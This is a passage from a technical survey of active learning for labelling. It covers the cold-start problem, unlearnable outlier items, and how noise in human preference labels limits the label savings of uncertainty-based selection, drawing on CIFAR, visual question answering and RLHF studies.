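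Tuning the classifier also requires labels. Lüth and colleagues tune it once, on the starting set, but their validation set is five times as large, so a start with 50 labelled images needs 250 more. Werner and colleagues used large validation sets to reduce noise and acknowledge that real projects could not obtain them. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but a team with the same label budget should not expect the same accuracies.

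### Costs outside the label count

Charts of accuracy against the number of labels leave out the work of choosing which items to label. Suppose selection needs 800 labels to reach the accuracy that random sampling reaches with 1,000, and a team starts with 100 random labels and adds 100 per round. Selection then saves 200 labels over seven rounds. If each label takes five minutes, that is 1,000 minutes, so selection saves time overall if each round adds less than about 143 minutes of people's time. If each label takes 30 seconds, the limit is about 14 minutes per round, and a single delay in retraining could cancel the benefit.

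Beck and colleagues found that retraining the model usually takes more time and energy than scoring the pool. Larger batches require fewer retraining rounds, and Beck and colleagues found that batch size had little effect on accuracy within a reasonable range, though Munjal and colleagues found inconsistent results across batch sizes. Continuing from the previous round's model instead of starting again also saves time, but it lowered accuracy in the early rounds. Training on well-chosen subsets of the labelled data was three times faster, with almost no loss of accuracy.

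Waiting for the next batch need not waste annotators' time if the team plans for it. In a live experiment described in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, the server took about three minutes to choose each batch of sentences, and the annotators used the time to rest.

### Simulated and live labelling

Most of the results so far come from simulations that reuse existing labels. *Rule Writing or Annotation* calls this idealised because it assumes an annotator who agrees perfectly with the conventions of the finished dataset. Its live experiment instead used seven computer science graduate students.

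*The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Rostamizadeh and Kagy, 2019) describes a live test in a production setting. The task was to train a model to split Thai text, which has no spaces between words, into words. Annotators labelled two samples from the same collection over the same period, one drawn at random and one chosen by model scores. The paper reports that several assumptions behind simulated tests largely did not hold.

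Live trials are also expensive to repeat. Running a simulation 50 times takes only computing time, but repeating a live trial means paying annotators to label both samples again. Researchers can use a live trial to test whether the assumptions of simulations hold, but they cannot tell from one trial whether a small gain is real, because a single run gives no measure of how much the results vary by chance.

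### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Choose the selection method and its settings on other datasets, then keep them fixed.
- Give random sampling the same starting labels, seeds, optimiser, regularisation and tuning effort.
- Use the measured spread between runs to decide how many are needed. Three are too few to detect a gain of one point.
- Score both models on the same random test set, and calculate its size before starting.
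- Compare the methods at several budgets, including the smallest one a real project might have.
- Count validation labels, labels spent on tuning and people's time for each round as part of the cost.
- Report every method tried, including those that lost.
- In a live trial, label both samples over the same period, with the same annotators and instructions.

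## What goes wrong when the model has seen few labels?

Uncertainty-based selection tends to do worst when a project has few labels, an early phase that researchers call the cold start. A model trained on few labels estimates its own uncertainty badly, so the method selects less useful items for people to review. The next model learns from those items, and its uncertainty estimates are poor in the same places.

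Suppose a reviewer has 100,000 chatbot answers, and 1% of them share a fault, such as quoting an old price. If the reviewer starts by labeling 100 answers at random, the chance that none of them has the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The reviewer will then have accepted every similar answer so far, and a classifier trained on those labels may rate the faulty answers as clearly acceptable. Sorting by uncertainty would put them near the bottom of the list, where the reviewer never reaches them. Retraining doesn't help, because no new label contradicts the prediction. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of the faulty answers.

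### A group that selection never reaches

Dasgupta's 2011 survey *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the learner never recovers. The items lie on a line in four groups. From left to right, the first holds 45% of the data and is negative, the second holds 5% and is positive, the third holds 5% and is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth holds 45% and is positive. The learner can only choose a threshold, and it labels everything below the threshold negative and everything above it positive.

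No threshold classifies all the groups correctly. The best one lies between the first and second groups and misclassifies only the left half of the third, for an error of 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of the third group misclassifies the whole second group, for an error of 5%.

A small random sample can come entirely from the two large groups, and with ten labels it does so 35% of the time. When it does, the first threshold falls between them, inside the third group, which sits at the centre of the line. The most uncertain items are those nearest the threshold, so every later query comes from the third group, and the threshold settles in the middle of it. The second group lies well below the threshold, so the learner treats its items as certain negatives and never queries them. The error stays at 5% even with unlimited labels.

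With 500 labels, random sampling finds the better threshold about 97% of the time by choosing the one that makes the fewest mistakes on those labels. About 25 of the labels fall in the second group and 12 or 13 in the left half of the third. With 50 labels, the expected counts are only 2.5 and 1.25, so random sampling often picks the wrong threshold too, but more labels correct the error.

Dasgupta describes an algorithm that avoids this problem by keeping every threshold that is still plausible and querying any item on which they disagree. If the first labels come from the two large groups, some plausible thresholds fall on each side of the second group, so the algorithm queries items there. A team using neural networks cannot list every classifier that fits its labels. It can train a committee of several, but that helps only if the members disagree about the missing group.

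### A boundary that cannot move back

Selection can also go wrong when the first labels cover both classes well. *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier that averages the labelled items in each of two classes and places the boundary halfway between the two averages. Uncertainty sampling selects the point on the boundary for labelling.

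Suppose the class averages start at −1 and 1, each based on three labels, and the true boundary is 0. The first query is at 0. If that item belongs to the lower class, the lower average rises to −0.75 and the boundary moves to 0.125. Every query lies between the averages, so each new label pulls one of them inward. Penzel and colleagues prove that the gap between the averages shrinks towards zero, so the boundary always settles somewhere.

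The boundary may settle in the wrong place. If the lower class's average ever rises above 0, the boundary can never return to 0. This can happen only when the classes overlap, so that an item above 0 sometimes belongs to the lower class. Early labels do the most damage because each one moves its class's average further. One query moves the average by an eighth of the gap between the two averages when the class has three labels, but by about half a percent of the gap when it has 100.

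In 1,000 simulated runs of 500 queries each, the probability that the true boundary was still reachable fell as labelling went on, and it was lower when the classes overlapped more. Penzel and colleagues then compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling over 10,000 runs, each starting with three labels per class. Uncertainty sampling placed the boundary more accurately when the classes were separate. When they overlapped, it did slightly better than random sampling for the first few queries, then levelled off while random sampling kept improving. The results were nearly the same when uncertainty sampling had to choose from a pool of 25,000 items.

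Penzel and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the poor results with neural networks, because a network's last layer resembles logistic regression. This suggestion is weaker than their proof, which concerns a classifier that relies on class averages. Selection distorts those averages immediately. Logistic regression instead estimates the probability of a label for a given item, and choosing which items to label does not bias that estimate as long as the true probabilities follow the logistic form.

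### Easy items first

Neural networks also do badly with small labelling budgets, whatever the cause. Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024), in *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, started with ten labelled CIFAR-10 images and added ten per round for 50 rounds. They tested four uncertainty scores and three methods that look for varied images. Almost all the methods failed to beat random sampling below 500 labels, which is 1% of the 50,000 images, and none beat it reliably below about 100. Zhao and colleagues ran only five seeds per method and were arguing for their own new low-budget method, but other groups have found the same pattern.

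Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large budgets call for opposite choices. In their theory, the data consist of an easy region and a hard region, and a separate learner handles each. If a share p of the items is easy, and the two regions receive m₁ and m₂ labels, the overall error is

p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(α m₂).

E is the error after a given number of labels, and α makes learning slower in the hard region. In a later paper, Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, use an example with half the items in each region, E(x) = e^(−x/10) and α = 0.05, so the hard region needs 20 times as many labels to reach the same error. Those values give:

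| Total labels | Easy / hard labels | Error, easy region | Error, hard region | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 / 5 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 / 10 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 5 / 15 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 150 / 50 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 100 / 100 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 50 / 150 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

With 20 labels, extra labels in the hard region barely reduce its error, so they help more in the easy region. With 200, the model has learned the easy region, so only labels in the hard region still help. The switch comes at about 63 labels, where the best choice is an even split, which random sampling gives on average. The theory assumes that labels in one region teach nothing about the other and that enough labels bring the error to zero. Neither is true of most real tasks, so the theory explains why a switch might happen but can't be used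 to predict when.

A new model's confidence is also too unreliable to identify the easy items. Hacohen and colleagues use typicality instead. An image is typical if it is close to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured on features a network has learned from the unlabelled pool. Their method, TypiClust, divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after the round, then picks the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no labels yet. Because it needs no labels, it can choose the first batch.

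On CIFAR-10, a semi-supervised method, which also trains on the unlabelled images, reached 93.2% accuracy with only ten labelled images chosen by TypiClust. Hacohen and colleagues report this as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Part of the gain must come from covering more of the categories. Ten random images from ten equally common categories miss 3.5 of them on average, and a classifier can't learn the name of a category it has no label for. But coverage doesn't explain the whole gain, because TypiClust also clearly beat random draws balanced across the categories.

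The gains are much smaller when the network trains only on the labelled images. Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten networks for each combination of method and budget on CIFAR-10 and report these average accuracies:

| Method | 200 labels | 8,000 labels | 30,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 31.8 | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| Least confidence | 29.7 | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| Entropy | 30.2 | 76.1 | 87.8 |
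| BALD | 30.8 | 76.3 | 88.0 |
| TypiClust | 34.1 | 75.7 | 87.1 |

The three uncertainty scores lose to random sampling by 1 to 2 points at 200 labels and beat it by less than a point at 30,000. TypiClust beats random sampling at 200 labels and loses to it at 30,000. At 8,000 labels the choice of method hardly matters. Even the best classifier in the table gets two in three images wrong at 200 labels, so none is good enough to use. Projects that start from pretrained features may get past this stage with far fewer labels.

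### Whether better uncertainty estimates would help

Hacohen and colleagues found that accurate uncertainty estimates did not fix the cold start, so bad estimates are not its only cause. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a second network, which started with ten labels and received ten more per round. Averaged over 100 models, choosing the images with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They suggest that ordinary uncertainty sampling does less harm because its poor estimates make it behave more like random sampling.

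This is good evidence that difficult images are a bad choice for the first labels, but it doesn't fully test selection by accurate uncertainty. The fully trained network's margins show which images remain hard after 50,000 labels, whereas a network trained on ten labels can classify almost no images reliably, including the easy ones. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) points out that a weak model whose stated probabilities match its accuracy will generally be about equally unsure of every item. Ranking items by that uncertainty would then do roughly as well as random sampling.

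### Two phases or three

In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (July 2026), Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi add a middle phase and try to explain the switches. They start from a known upper limit on a model's error on new data. The limit is the sum of four terms: the error on the labelled items, the mismatch between those items and the whole pool, the model's capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and a statistical margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. They propose that the largest term determines which items are worth labelling. Early on, the mismatch is largest, which favours typical items. A coverage phase follows, which favours items far from those already labelled. Finally, the error on the labelled items is largest, which favours uncertain ones.

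The mismatch and the statistical margin fall towards zero, but the error on the labelled items does not if some labels are unpredictable. If the mismatch is the largest term at first, another term must therefore overtake it eventually. The proof guarantees this one change, but it does not establish three phases or their order. It also assumes that after some point every part of the data has a chance of being selected. Dasgupta's learner violates this assumption because it never samples the second group, so the theory does not cover the worst kind of cold start.

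In the experiments, Machnio and colleagues tracked a measurable stand-in for each term and fitted straight-line segments to find where the trends changed. The table gives their breakpoints, in numbers of labels, for three and four segments:

| Data | Three segments | Four segments |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 and 8,300 | 500, 5,500 and 9,100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,700 and 37,900 | 5,900, 34,600 and 37,900 |
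| CIFAR-100, self-supervised features | 700 and 11,000 | 700, 7,500 and 16,400 |
| Skin lesions | 7,000 and 10,000 | 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 |

Machnio and colleagues compared the fits using a score that penalises extra segments. The score kept improving up to five segments on all four rows, so their choice of three is a judgement in favour of simplicity. That choice affects the answer, because adding a fourth segment moves the first breakpoint on CIFAR-10 from 5,000 labels to 500.

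The rankings of the methods broadly follow the predicted order. On CIFAR-100, TypiClust led by about 2 points up to roughly 5,000 labels, a coverage method did better in the middle range, and uncertainty and mixed methods did best beyond about 30,000. By then, people have labelled at least 60% of the 50,000 images, so there is little labelling left to save. On the skin-lesion images, the differences from random sampling were smaller and less consistent.

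Machnio and colleagues also switched between three methods at the breakpoints, and this worked better than any fixed method they compared, but they had found the breakpoints from finished runs. A team in the middle of a project could not find them this way, because the procedure scales each measure by its range over the whole run, and one measure compares the labelled set with the category frequencies of the entire pool, which are unknown until the pool is labelled.

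### Telling which phase a project is in

Hacohen and Weinshall claim that their method, SelectAL, can identify the phase in advance. Before each round, it removes about 5% of the labelled items in three ways (the most typical, the least typical or random ones) and trains a model on what remains each time. If removing the typical items lowers accuracy most, the next round should add more typical items. If removing the atypical ones lowers it most, the next round should use a method suited to large budgets. On the image collections they tested, SelectAL always moved from typical items to random sampling and then to the large-budget method, and it matched the best method at nearly every budget.

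The test is hardest to run when labels are few, which is also when a team most needs it. With 200 labels on CIFAR-10, the team removes ten, one per category, and then has to measure a small change in accuracy. Even if each of the 200 labels is used in turn as a test item, the standard error at 30% accuracy is about 3 points. Testing the three models on the same items reduces the noise, but adding labels for 100 typical images at that budget gained only 2.3 points over random sampling, and removing ten labels should change accuracy much less.

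Bae and colleagues tried to replicate SelectAL, which had no public code, and got very inconsistent estimates of the phase and much worse accuracy than the original paper reports. They say it is hard in practice to know whether a budget is high or low for a given problem. Their own method, Uncertainty Herding, favours items that represent many others and, instead of estimating a phase, gradually gives more weight to uncertainty as labels accumulate and the model's probabilities become more reliable. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods in essentially all their tests. Machnio and colleagues, however, found it the worst method on CIFAR-10 when adding ten labels per round.

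No one has yet shown a dependable way to detect this phase in advance, but warning signs include a category or known type of fault with no labels, and a classifier that does little better than always guessing the most common verdict. A team can also hold back some labels and compare the classifier's stated confidence with how often it is right. If answers it rates at 95% are correct only 70% of the time, its confidence is a poor reason to skip an answer. Rescaling the probabilities to match its actual accuracy won't fix the selection when there are only two verdicts, because the usual correction divides every score by the same number and leaves the order of the list unchanged. None of these checks reveals a fault that nobody has thought of and no label covers. Choosing part of each round at random offers some protection against such faults.

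## What happens when the most uncertain items cannot be learned?

More labels fix some cold starts, but they don't help with items the model can't learn. Suppose a reviewer has to open a customer's order to judge certain chatbot answers, while the classifier sees only the text. The classifier will stay uncertain about those answers no matter how many verdicts it gets, so uncertainty-based selection will keep sending them to the reviewer. Researchers call groups of similar items like these collective outliers. The most detailed evidence about them comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture.

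### Failure on questions about pictures

In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues compared random sampling with least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout passes, BALD and three versions of core-set selection, which picks items far from anything already labelled. They used five models, from simple logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on pictures paired with text. Two of their four datasets were small, with 4,000 to 5,000 questions about food or sport and only 20 possible answers. The other two, VQA-2 and GQA, had 400,000 and 900,000 questions and well over 1,000 possible answers each. The starting set held between 5% and 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%.

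No method reliably beat random sampling. The methods did worse than random sampling with LXMERT on the sport questions. On GQA, they matched it or fell slightly behind. Least confidence was slightly ahead on the small datasets with an LSTM-CNN, but that network's results also varied the most between training runs.

The usual explanations don't fit these results well. Too few initial labels is an unlikely cause, because selection still failed on VQA-2 with the largest starting set, 200,000 labelled questions, although it did relatively better than with a smaller one. Core-set selection also failed, even though it avoids picking near-duplicates. The results on the small datasets rule out a long list of possible answers as the cause. The data themselves may be the problem, since labelling the second half of VQA-2 raised accuracy by only 2 points.

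### Mapping what a model can learn

Karamcheti and colleagues examined the data with dataset maps, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. A network usually trains on the same data several times, and each complete pass is an epoch. After each epoch e, a program records p_e, the probability the network gives to an item's correct answer. Over E epochs, the item has two coordinates:

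confidence = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability = √[ (1/E) Σ (p_e − confidence)² ]

Suppose the five recorded probabilities for one question are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. Its confidence is 0.07 and its variability is 0.02, so the network was wrong throughout. Another question with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.46 and a variability of 0.26. The network kept changing its prediction, which suggests that it was still learning something. Easy items have high confidence and low variability.

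In the visual question answering datasets, 25–30% of items were low on both measures. Karamcheti and colleagues sampled 100 of these hard items and sorted all of them into recognisable groups. In VQA-2, some questions required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car's hood. In GQA, some questions were underspecified, such as asking what is on a shelf that holds several things, and others required several steps of reasoning.

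Early on, the selection methods took a large share of the items with confidence below 0.25. They moved to easier items only when the low-confidence ones began to run out. Random sampling took each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

Every family of scores selects these items, but for different reasons. Least confidence and entropy choose them because a network that can't read has no basis for favouring any of thousands of answers. BALD should in principle ignore items on which every version of the model is equally unsure, but the network's predictions on these questions also varied between dropout passes, so BALD scored them as informative. Core-set selection chooses them because they look unlike the labelled items. Even after some are labelled, the rest still look unfamiliar because the network never learns a useful representation of them.

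If 27% of a pool is unlearnable, 1,000 randomly chosen labels include about 730 learnable items. A method that fills 60% of its choices with unlearnable items gets only 400 learnable items from the same number of labels. Each of those would have to improve the model about 1.8 times as much as a random learnable item for the method to match random sampling.

### Removing the unlearnable items

To test whether these items caused the failure, Karamcheti and colleagues multiplied each item's confidence by its variability, removed the items with the lowest products from the pool and repeated the experiment. With half the pool removed, selection matched the accuracy of random sampling with as little as a half to a third of the labels. The gain was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool and smaller still at 10%.

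This is good evidence that the contents of the pool caused the failure, but it doesn't isolate the unlearnable items as the cause. The product is also low for very easy items, whose confidence hardly varies. Unlearnable items made up only 25–30% of the pool, so removing half of it must have removed many others as well.

A team also cannot use the filter to choose what to label. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so calculating it requires labeling every item in the pool and training a model on all of them. Karamcheti and colleagues used the maps only to diagnose the failure.

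Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found a similar failure in text. Their model, a large version of RoBERTa, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pool combined 20,000 items each from the SNLI, ANLI and WANLI datasets. They started with 500 labels, added 500 per round up to 4,000, and ran the experiment five times. No method consistently beat random sampling. The uncertainty methods chose mostly easy items at first and hard ones later, probably because the early model could not yet tell which items were hard.

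The researchers then removed the 25% of each collection with the lowest products. The table shows the lead over random sampling in points of accuracy. MNLI is a fourth collection that was not part of the pool. The entropy score averages over dropout passes.

| Test data | Entropy, full pool | Entropy, 25% removed | BALD, full pool | BALD, 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
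| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Removing the items improved selection relative to random sampling in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the resulting leads are still under a point, and results often varied by a point or more between runs. Only entropy's lead on MNLI is clearly larger than that variation.

### Hard items that are worth learning

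Discarding every item a model finds hard would also be a mistake. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model fills a blank with one of two options. A random third gave 73.3% accuracy, the hardest-to-learn third gave 77.9%, and the third with the highest variability gave 78.7%. The full data gave only slightly more, 79.7%. People had checked WinoGrande's labels rigorously, so its hard items were mostly difficult questions with correct answers.

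On SNLI, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to flag probable labelling errors from the confidence score, then re-annotated 50 flagged and 50 unflagged items by hand. They judged 76% of the flagged items mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. Low confidence can mean that the label is wrong, the question has no clear answer, the model lacks a necessary ability, or the item is simply difficult.

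The best level of difficulty also depends on the test. Snijders and colleagues trained models on 4,000 items chosen by difficulty. Training on only the two hardest levels gave 33.6% accuracy on SNLI, about the same as guessing among three labels, while training on easy and medium items gave 86.0%. On ANLI, which has the hardest questions, a mix of medium and hard items gave 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium items.

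A model may also need easy items to learn from difficult ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable 17% of WinoGrande, it performed at chance. When they replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones, the model learned and did better than with a random sample of the same size.

### Scores that try to avoid them

Density weighting multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, which lowers the scores of isolated oddities. For example, a garbled answer with an uncertainty of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.1 scores 0.09, while an ordinary answer with 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.30. But collective outliers resemble one another and can make up a quarter of the pool. One with an uncertainty of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it still ranks above the ordinary answer. This weakness is an inference from how the score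 works, since Karamcheti and colleagues did not include density weighting in their comparison. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* also objects to filtering by density because an unusual item can share features that make its label informative about common ones, and because density is a surprisingly poor guide to which complex inputs are unrepresentative.

A simpler idea is to skip the most uncertain items. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), which concerns software that reads sheet music, explores choosing items near the mean or a quartile of the uncertainty scores. How well a fixed cut-off like this works depends on how many outliers there are. If 30% of the pool were unlearnable and all of it ranked highest, the upper quartile would still fall inside that group.

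*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* proposes a score called expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It asks how much an item's label would tell the model about the label of another input, drawn at random from those the model will have to judge:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y*).

Here y is the label of the candidate x, y* is the label of the random input x*, and I is their mutual information, the expected fall in uncertainty about one label from learning the other. If learning a candidate's label would not reduce uncertainty about the labels of other inputs, its EPIG is zero. In a simulated problem with a pool of 100,000 items, BALD did far worse than random sampling because it kept choosing extreme items, while EPIG did better than both. EPIG also beat both on three versions of a handwritten-digit task. EPIG's lead over BALD was largest when the model had to tell 1s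 from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that with pretrained features, EPIG convincingly beat random sampling in cases where BALD failed to.

Those experiments mostly test whether a score avoids irrelevant items, which is easier than avoiding unlearnable ones. EPIG relies on the model's own estimate of what it would learn from a label. If a network wrongly predicts that an answer about one street sign will help with the next, it may keep selecting such questions, though this is also an inference.

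Karamcheti and colleagues suggest abstention but did not test it. A team would train a second classifier to recognise questions outside the model's abilities and use its output to adjust the uncertainty scores. They also suggest redrawing the dataset map after each round from the labels collected so far, and training a classifier on it to separate learnable items from the rest. Both methods need some labelled outliers first.

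Reducible loss makes the distinction directly, but only once the labels exist. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, train a small second model on data held out from the main training set. They then score each item by

loss of the current model − loss of the held-out model,

where the loss is −ln of the probability given to the recorded label. An item scores high if the current model gets it wrong but a model trained on other data gets it right. For example:

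| Item | Current model's probability | Held-out model's probability | Current loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Unlearnable | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| Learnable, not yet learned | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Choosing by reducible loss instead of loss alone picks the learnable item over the unlearnable one. On Clothing-1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, Mindermann and colleagues' method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order and reached 72% accuracy instead of 70%. This reduces computation, but because both losses use the label, the score can only help choose which reviewed answers to train on, not which answers to review.

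Before labelling, the nearest equivalent is to estimate how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, and recent results on that are mixed. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used a version of the ImageNet photographs with exactly calculable epistemic uncertainty. It reports that choosing by that quantity gained 1.6 times as much accuracy as choosing by entropy, and reached the same mid-range performance with 47.8% fewer labels. Real projects have to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In *Decoupled PFNs* (2026), choosing by such an estimate clearly beat random sampling on three real datasets, but no single score was best everywhere. *probly* (2026), which presents software for measuring uncertainty, reports that total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty. Its proposed explanation is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. Total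 uncertainty could be a much worse guide when the model cannot learn part of its pool.

### Unlearnable items in a review queue

None of these experiments had a person review a chatbot's answers, so the parallels are inferences. The closest parallel is an answer that a reviewer can judge only by opening the customer's order. The reviewer's verdict is correct, but a classifier that sees only the text can't predict it, just as a network that can't read has no way to predict the word on a car. Giving the classifier the order record would make these answers learnable.

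When a reviewer cannot check a claim, the label is doubtful. If an answer cites an obscure court ruling and the reviewer has five minutes, the verdict may depend on how plausible the citation sounds. A classifier trained on such labels learns, at best, to recognise plausible citations. More labels of the same kind would only make it more confident in judging citations that way.

Prompts with no agreed answer resemble the underspecified questions in GQA. People comparing two wedding toasts may disagree because they want different things, and repeated labels don't average out this disagreement as they do random disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the usual Bradley–Terry set-up assumes a fixed reward for each response and treats all remaining randomness as label noise. Such a reward model may learn nearly equal rewards for the two toasts, and entropy-based selection will then keep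 choosing pairs like this. *AERO* (2026) describes a filter for ambiguous pairs based on the average entropy of the predictions from several reward estimates, which is the quantity BALD subtracts. Early in training, that filter might also discard pairs that the model hasn't learned yet.

A small review budget makes the problem more serious. In visual question answering, unlearnable items made up at least a quarter of the pool, but a much smaller share can use up a small budget. Suppose 2% of the company's 100,000 answers are impossible to judge, and they all rank as most uncertain. Those 2,000 answers would take up all 900 labels the reviewer assigns after the random start. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them.

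A "cannot judge" button would let the reviewer skip these answers and let the company count them. If 2% of the random starting set gets that mark and 40% of a later batch does, the selection method is picking out a group of outliers. The company can also test whether the classifier learns from the answers the reviewer can judge. It could label 100 from the suspect group, train with and without 50 of them, and compare accuracy on the other 50. A test this small would reveal a rise from 50% to 80%, but not a rise of a few points. If accuracy doesn't improve, the company should stop labeling that group for training and have people check those answers whenever a mistake would matter.

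## Does noise in the human labels cancel the gain?

Even when a reviewer can judge an answer and the classifier can learn from the verdict, a second reviewer may disagree. Two people who compare the same pair of responses typically choose the same one 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Theory for simple classifiers suggests that, with this much disagreement, uncertainty-based selection still needs at least about 40–75% as many labels as random sampling. It may save no labels at all when pairs look close for reasons the reward model does not account for.

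### How often people agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Two labellers still agreed only 72% of the time. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on one subset, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

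Other projects found similar rates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 randomly chosen samples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, who mostly used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". That dataset already excluded comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

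People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate could easily be off by 10 points.

Some of this noise comes from unclear tasks. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the rate of unanimous judgements about correctness from 61% to 75%. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

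Published agreement figures can understate label noise when a team has filtered its labels first. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the first ratings of helpfulness had a kappa of 0.465 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Keeping only the three most similar ratings out of up to five raised it to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule, also dropped the items with large remaining disagreements, and reported 0.890. If five people answered a two-way question at random, at least three would always match, so figures like these are a poor measure of the noise in a single label.

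### What a noise floor does to the saving

Binary search, which found the length limit for chatbot answers with so few verdicts, can still work if errors are equally likely on all items. Suppose each verdict is wrong 17% of the time. If nine reviewers vote on each answer, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Ten steps then take 90 verdicts and locate the limit to within 0.001, with about a 9% chance that at least one step goes the wrong way. Random sampling would still need on the order of 1,000 verdicts or more.

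The saving is smaller when reviewers disagree most about the items the model still has to learn. Suppose 80% of answers are clear-cut, and the other 20% form one group on which reviewers split 55 to 45. Even the best classifier will contradict 45% of the verdicts on that group, which gives a noise floor of 9% of all verdicts. On that group, the classifier only has to learn which way the majority leans, and guessing wrong would add 2 points to its error.

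Identifying the majority with 95% confidence takes about 270 verdicts from the group. Selection can take them all from the group, while random sampling needs about 1,350 verdicts to get that many from it. With a split of 52.5 to 47.5, selection needs about 1,080 verdicts and random sampling about 5,400. Selection needs a fifth as many verdicts in both cases, so its advantage is a constant factor, whereas in the noise-free binary search the advantage kept growing with the precision required.

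The saving factor is one divided by the contested group's share of the pool, so it would be only two if half of all answers were contested in this way. The general theory gives a similar result. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) states that the bounds in Hanneke's 2014 book on active learning imply a saving proportional to 1/(lowest achievable error) as the model approaches that error.

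### Final error and the size of the gain

Mussmann and Liang tested this relationship on 21 real datasets from the OpenML collection, in areas from healthcare to physics. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on 100 random labels followed by up to 900 more. For each dataset, they divided the number of labels random sampling needed to reach a given error by the number uncertainty sampling needed. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error after training on all the data, or 0.67 when calculated on ranks. On datasets where that final error was below 10%, random sampling needed at least three times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

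A simulation with two overlapping classes shows the same pattern. When the classes overlapped so much that no classifier could get below 21% error, uncertainty sampling never reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of even 1.1. When the lowest possible error was about 1%, random sampling needed about 1,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with 200.

A high final error can also come from a classifier that is too weak for the task. The 21 datasets also exclude those where logistic regression was barely better than always guessing the most common label. Still, results with neural networks on images fit the pattern. Mussmann and Liang cite sixfold savings on handwritten digits (1% error), twofold savings on CIFAR-10 (10%) and none on CIFAR-100 (35%). Beck and colleagues also found a larger saving on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

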